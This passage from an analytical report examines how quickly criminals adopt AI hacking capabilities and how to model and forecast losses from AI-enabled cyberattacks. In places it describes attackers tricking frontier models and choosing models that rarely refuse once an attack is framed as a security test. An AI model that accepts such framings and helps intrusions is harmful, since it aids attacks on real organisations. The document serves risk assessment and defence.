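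The negative number makes sense because the model in the institute's test had to complete the whole attack alone. The extortionist could step in whenever Claude got stuck, so a less capable model was good enough. A test of unaided attacks is likely to give late warning of crimes that a person commits with a model's help.

In the April test, the model carried out an intrusion with no human help after the target was chosen. Criminals may not have done the same yet. In Google's cloud case from the second quarter of 2026, agents carried out a campaign almost unaided, but the attacker had already broken into the system where they ran. If that case counts, the delay was under three months; otherwise, there is still no confirmed case of criminals doing what the model did.

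Another capability has no confirmed criminal use. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Google's analysts suspect that attackers already do something similar with patches, but the delay can't be measured until a case is confirmed. Leaving out unfinished cases like this one would make the typical delay look too short, because the sample would include only capabilities that criminals have already taken up.

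The public also learns of crimes late. Google described its cloud case in September, three to five months after it happened. A three-month delay between test and crime would give investigators some warning, but someone relying on published cases would think the delay was twice as long.

### Did the April test give early warning?

On 22 June, the intelligence agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk "over the coming months". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), they expected attackers to exploit known weaknesses faster, and they expected most groups other than capable states to rely on commercial or open-source tools. The rise began in September, and the NCSC saw attackers use frameworks and cheap open models against known weaknesses. This was a good forecast, made about two months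 after the April result and much better timed than most warnings from 2023.

The forecasters may have been right partly for the wrong reason, though. If the capability of new models caused the rise, we would expect attackers to have used the best models they could get. But the FBI found that cheap Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominated on the ARTEX systems attackers controlled. The NCSC wrote that the tools these agents use give a typical attacker no new capability. The main change over the summer may have been that someone packaged existing capabilities and gave them away.

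*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, makes a similar point about testing, arguing that the risk comes from the whole system: the model, the software around it, its tools and how much it may do alone. Booz Allen sells cyber services and wants the United States to invest more in both attack and defence, but it seems right about this. A forecaster would learn more about next year's crime by testing the cheapest open-weight models, inside free frameworks, on networks as badly maintained as real ones. The most useful result would be the cost of each successful break-in. Tests of the best models are more useful for predicting what the cheap ones will do later.

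### What shortens the delay and what lengthens it

Packaging saves attackers the most work, because they no longer have to write their own coordinating software, as GTG-1002 did. With cheap models, they can afford to attack many targets at once even if most of the attacks fail.

Stolen and resold access also helps criminals. Greig cites an Amazon investigation into groups that stole keys to AI services and used them to run agents that searched for more keys. A stolen key lets criminals avoid the price and the risk of a ban, but the model still refuses the same requests.

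Safeguards seem to slow attackers down. ARTEX works with Claude and GPT models, but most attackers chose models that rarely refused if the user called the attack a security test. If safeguards keep criminals on open-weight models, defenders gain roughly six or seven months, which is how far those models lag behind the best ones. The delay is shorter if criminals can trick the best models, as GTG-1002 did, and longer if criminals keep choosing cheap models over the best open-weight ones.

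The agents also make so many attempts that security software easily detects them, which protects companies where someone responds in time. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. And many criminals have no reason to change, because buying a stolen password or phoning an employee still works.

The price of computing is unlikely to deter attackers. In Verizon's data, the median ransom was about $140,000 and 31% of victims paid, so a ransomware attack that reaches the point of a demand brings in very roughly $43,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker paying that much per attempt would break even if about one attempt in 260 led to a demand. This leaves out wages, servers and money laundering, but even at ten times the cost, about one in 26 would be enough.

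### How each view reads the autumn

Within about four months of ARTEX's release, attackers had used it in Europe, Asia and the United States. Those who think AI-enabled methods are spreading fast can cite this as a sign that their main prediction for 2027, routine agent-run intrusion, is coming true early. The argument is weaker for criminals, because the users investigators have described include Chinese state-backed groups and a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, which attacked more than 200 organisations in October. The South Korean thefts were for money, but a few such cases don't make a method routine among criminals.

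The rise fits the criminologists' explanation better than their forecast. A security engineer built the tool, other people copied it, and they used it against old weaknesses, much as Collier and Clayton would expect. The criminologists' explanation is also that methods spread fast when unskilled users have little left to do. But their findings implied that only skilled groups would use agents for intrusions. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. If many such people are doing so, the forecast was wrong, but the FBI's warnings don't show how many beginners have succeeded.

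The autumn attacks closely fit the NCSC's view, since they were familiar attacks made faster and cheaper, and people still chose the targets. However, the agency did not expect the change to be so abrupt, with a marked rise within three months.

### Data that could decide by mid-2027

| Data | Fast spread | Slow, for ordinary tasks | Steady strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Rapid7's incidents in which AI appeared (8% in the third quarter of 2026) | Well above 20% | About 10% | Rising a little each quarter |
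| Criminal forum posts after July 2026 | Beginners rent frameworks, report thefts and rent again | Beginners complain and give up | Mostly skilled users report success |
| Attackers in investigated framework cases | Mostly ordinary criminals | States and a few skilled gangs | Many kinds, with people directing the work |
| Japanese breaches, counting each attack once | Far above spring 2026 | Back near the spring level | Moderately above it |

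The third row is the most useful, because the autumn evidence is weakest on who the attackers were. Evidence for the first row is easier to get but harder to trust, since investigators are now looking for AI and will find more of it. Rapid7 could help by rechecking a sample of its early 2026 incidents with today's methods. The last row would require Japan's commission to publish how many of its reports came from the same attack on a supplier.

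The 2026 edition of Verizon's report covered breaches up to October 2025. If the next edition keeps the same calendar, it will include only the first two months of the rise.

Zero Energy is a cleaner test of whether capability results predict crime. If open-weight models can break into networks of that kind by mid-2027, and criminals adopt the ability as quickly as they adopted ARTEX, investigators should see more agent-run break-ins at well-defended companies by the end of 2027. If the models arrive on time but these break-ins do not increase, something other than model capability is limiting criminals.

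## Turning incident records into probabilities

An insurer setting next year's premiums, or a hospital deciding how much to spend on security, needs a numerical estimate of the risk from AI-enabled attacks and some idea of how wrong it might be. Some forecasters split the expected loss into factors, estimate each one from incident data or expert opinion, and multiply them. Others ask many people how probable a specific event is and later check how accurate the answers were.

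### A chain of four factors

The first method starts from a simple product:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The groups make 5,000 attempts, succeed 500 times and cause $50 million in losses.

The forecaster then applies an uplift to each factor. If AI lets each group make 20% more attempts and raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, the groups succeed 720 times and losses reach $72 million, a rise of 44%, because the two gains multiply. If AI also brought in 20% more groups and raised the loss per success by 20%, losses would be about $104 million, more than double the original figure, although each factor had risen by only 20%.

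*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the logic of this method to nuclear and aerospace engineering. It also describes FAIR, a framework that splits cyber risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs.

Few incident records measure these factors directly. Breach reports, for example, count only successful attacks. The forecaster has to fill the gaps with assumptions.

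### How the uncertainties combine

Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that each factor lies between half and twice the best guess. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(4 × (ln 2)²) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

So if four factors are each uncertain by a factor of two, their product is uncertain by a factor of about four. In the example without AI, that gives a range of $12.5 million to $200 million.

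Independence is a strong assumption. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 16 either way, from about $3 million to $800 million. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be uncertain by a factor of about nine.

A Monte Carlo simulation turns such ranges into probabilities. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs above a given amount is the probability of exceeding it. If the errors in the example are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, losses exceed $100 million in about 21% of runs without AI. With the two 20% gains, the share rises to about 35%.

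The relative effect of AI can be less uncertain than the total. If there are really 200 groups, both the $50 million and the $72 million double, but the increase is still 44%. This helps only if the forecaster knows the gains from AI fairly well.

### A baseline for ransomware against small firms

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply this method to AI. It models nine scenarios, from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to leading intelligence services stealing secrets. The others cover data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, floods of traffic that knock websites offline, and ransomware or sabotage attacks on small and large targets. For each scenario, the paper splits the chance of success into ATT&CK steps, all of which the attacker has to complete.

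The worked example concerns gangs of about ten people who exploit a software flaw to break into a company with $10–50 million in revenue, then steal its data and lock its files. The baseline assumes that AI gives the gangs no meaningful help.

| Factor | Best guess | 5th to 95th percentile | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 | An estimate of 700 ransomware affiliates, narrowed by size, target and method |
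| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 | Working time per attack, and records of past successes |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | A separate range for each step | Nine uncertain steps, such as 60% for getting in and 65% for lateral movement |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million | Sophos' surveys of victims |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 | Sophos' surveys, and data from Coveware and Chainalysis showing that about 30% of victims pay |

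Multiplying the best guesses gives a loss of about $102 million a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom part to all affiliates and got roughly $600 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but it depends on all affiliates earning about the same and doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the loss.

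Some of the inputs could easily be very different. To get from 80 suitable gangs to 10, Murray and colleagues assumed that 40% use double extortion, although their sources gave figures from 30% to 96% for closely related practices. Coveware found data theft in 84% of its cases in late 2021. Using 84% instead of 40% would give about 20 gangs and $200 million in losses. That may be too many gangs, since some steal data without locking files.

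The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. The records show about three to six successes per affiliate per year. For this estimate, Murray and colleagues treated an affiliate as one person, which gives a gang of ten about 35 successes a year, but elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole gang. Ten gangs would cause about $280 million in losses if each had 35 successes, but $32 million if each had four. The chosen figure of 200 attempts implies about 13 successes per gang, which is between these two readings.

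If victim counts show how often gangs succeed, a forecaster can use those counts directly, without estimating how many attacks gangs attempt or how often they fail. To estimate what AI changes, the forecaster needs both estimates again, because AI may affect the number of attempts and the failure rate differently.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

No incident record shows how much a given AI model raises a gang's chance of success, so modellers ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) is a pilot study of a single step, in which criminals create and deploy malware inside a large American company. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills. The fastest human teams had solved these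 puzzles in times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if it were the hardest one their AI model could solve.

The answers were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else in the chain changed, the first range would raise expected losses by 20–40% and the second by 60–160%.

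The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed more as the puzzles got harder. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. The first group thought a model this good would add a lot to the limited skills of most gangs. The second thought neat puzzles were too unlike real malware development. One expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so the answers may have depended partly on who was in each group. Only seven experts finished, and they had 15 minutes per puzzle. The modellers dropped the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

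For the December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues added BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to give two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The human panel covered only the ransomware scenario for small firms, because that scenario alone had ten factors and five difficulty levels, which required 50 estimates from each expert per full round.

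For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both panels covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected total losses to rise much more, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low, unless the humans were too pessimistic.

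### Results and their ranges

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses, most of all in amateur phishing. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised them further. The increases came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios and from more effective or costlier attacks in others.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. In the simulated experts' reasoning, current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which lowered the average even where the best guess hardly changed. The espionage result is hard to reconcile with GTG-1002, which used Claude for most of its tactical work a month before the modellers ran their final simulations.

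For ransomware against small firms, the simulated panel's estimates give these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end. Its $103 million can't be compared with the $102 million baseline to judge how much AI adds, because the first figure is the peak of a lopsided simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. The two rows can be compared with each other, and they suggest that a much better model would roughly double the most likely loss. Models have improved so much in a year that the second row is probably closer to the present.

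Both rows assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the model and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

### The objection that these are guesses

A result like "$102 million" comes from multiplying guesses together, and it looks more reliable than the judgements behind it. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that more detail can create "a false sense of accuracy". Several of them, including Murray, build such models, so they are partly criticising their own work.

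Most risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and estimating all of those correlations would require more guesses. Using AI to simulate the experts is also somewhat circular, since the estimates of how dangerous AI is come from the kind of system being assessed. Nobody has checked the results against enough outcomes to know whether the method works.

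A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that it would be better to ask experts directly about the outcome of interest. The modellers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and said they were working on adding simulated networks and incident trackers. Asking directly may be better for forecasting a single event, but an answer of "$200 million" doesn't show whether the expert expects more gangs or more successful ones, so it is harder to revise when evidence about either arrives.

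The modellers' main reply is that explicit guesses can be corrected. Experts can find the exact number they disagree about, which they can't do with a label such as "high risk". In the baseline, for example, anyone can replace 40% with 84% and see the total double. This is a good reason to publish the models, but it doesn't make their current totals reliable. The models seem more useful for finding which assumption matters most, or which defence would help most, than for setting an insurance premium. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest building several different models and checking whether they rank the options in the same order.

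Correction also requires somebody to compare the guesses with what happens. Forecasting tournaments do this as a matter of routine.

### What forecasters have been asked

Metaculus is a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events. In May 2023, two of its users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely ...* whether people would blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. They asked the same question about the theft of trade secrets and similar property in *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed to ...*. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal ...* (2025) covered the following year.

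| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster blamed on an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 1%, from 84 forecasters | No |
| Theft of intellectual property blamed on an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 5%, from 63 forecasters | No well-known public case fits |
| Large attack with an important role for generative AI, in 2025 | 19%, from three forecasters | Depends on the meaning of "large-scale" |

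The last question attracted very little interest. In January 2025, its community prediction on Metaculus was 5%, based on one person's forecast. Whether the event has occurred is also debatable. The extortionist who used Claude Code that summer attacked at least 17 organisations, which is a lot for one criminal but few compared with the largest earlier attacks.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative was more precise when it asked about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. It listed the 19 countries that counted, which excluded attacks in Poland or Spain. The list didn't settle how serious an attack had to be, however. An attacker used commercial AI to get into a Mexican water utility that winter, and whether such a case counts depends on whether the attacker must interrupt the water supply or only gain access.

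The outcomes of some forecasts depend more on how institutions react than on the attacks themselves. The State of AI Report predicted that an AI cyberattack would lead to an emergency session of a collective-security body. The prediction is due to be graded in October 2026, and incidents that led only to briefings and communiqués would count as near misses. The forecast could therefore fail because diplomats were cautious, even if the attacks were severe.

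Questions about capability are easier to settle. Mantic's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* reproduces a prediction market that has six score ranges, a fixed set of 40 tasks and a named source for the answer. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the tasks, which ruled out the lowest range. Easier scoring may be one reason forecasters know more about what models can do than about what criminals do with them.

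Expert panels can also consider events with no close precedent. In July 2026, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reported a small survey of experts about AI that helps attackers develop worms, or self-spreading programs, that destroy data. If such AI were widely available, the experts' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 would roughly triple. Expected yearly damages would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

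This forecast is conditional on the ability becoming widely available. If the probability were 5% without the ability and 15% with it, and the ability had a 20% chance of becoming widely available, the overall probability would be 7%, so the overall risk would not have tripled. If the ability doesn't spread, nobody can check the 15% forecast against outcomes.

Counting past incidents is little help in estimating the odds of the largest disasters, which would be far larger than any on record. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

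### Scoring a forecast

A question is scorable if even two people inclined to disagree would agree on the answer. It needs a deadline, a threshold, a named source and a rule for what happens if the source stops publishing, all of which are missing from "Will AI make ransomware worse?"

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all of a forecaster's questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the infrastructure disaster, the crowd's 1% gives:

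(0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001

A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

Unclear wording in a question can affect a forecast's score more than the forecaster's skill does. A reasonable judge could have answered the 2025 question either yes or no. The 19% forecast scores 0.036 if the answer is no and 0.656 if it is yes, which is 18 times worse.

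The Brier score is also bad at distinguishing forecasts of rare events. If a disaster doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% both score almost zero, although the first implies ten times the risk. Telling apart two forecasters who differ this way takes hundreds of similar questions. Forecasts of more common events, such as a published percentage crossing a threshold, give useful feedback much sooner.

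### Three questions for the end of 2027

These questions use sources that already exist and thresholds that current trends might or might not reach.

| Question | Source | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI appear in more than 20% of the incidents Rapid7 tracks in the fourth quarter of 2027? | Rapid7's quarterly threat report | 8% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Will complaints that mention AI account for more than 10% of the losses reported to the FBI for 2027? | The annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center | 4.3% in 2025 |
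| Will there be at least 180 listed attacks from 2027 in which AI did part of the attack work? | The public list *AI Hacking Incidents*, as it stands on 31 March 2028 | 79 in 2026, up to 17 November |

If a source stops publishing or changes its definition of AI involvement, the question is void. The threshold in the third question is about twice the 2026 pace, which comes to roughly 90 attacks a year.

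Each question is about what a source will report, so it can be scored, but reports may not match the crime that actually occurs. A yes to all three would be much stronger evidence of growth than a yes to one, because investigators, victims and journalists notice AI for different reasons.

The first question shows how to turn a record into a probability. Rapid7's 8% would grow to about 10%, 17% or 61% by late 2027, depending on which of the three earlier techniques used as precedents it matched in speed. Suppose a forecaster gives these paths weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. The slowest almost certainly doesn't pass the threshold, and the fastest almost certainly does. The middle one falls just short, but because the projection could be off by a few percentage points, it might have a 35% chance of passing. The weighted average is about one in three. The forecaster might then raise this somewhat,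 because investigators are now looking harder for AI.

The weights are also guesses, but a sceptic can replace them and calculate a different probability. Rapid7's figures for late 2027 will help show which guess was better.
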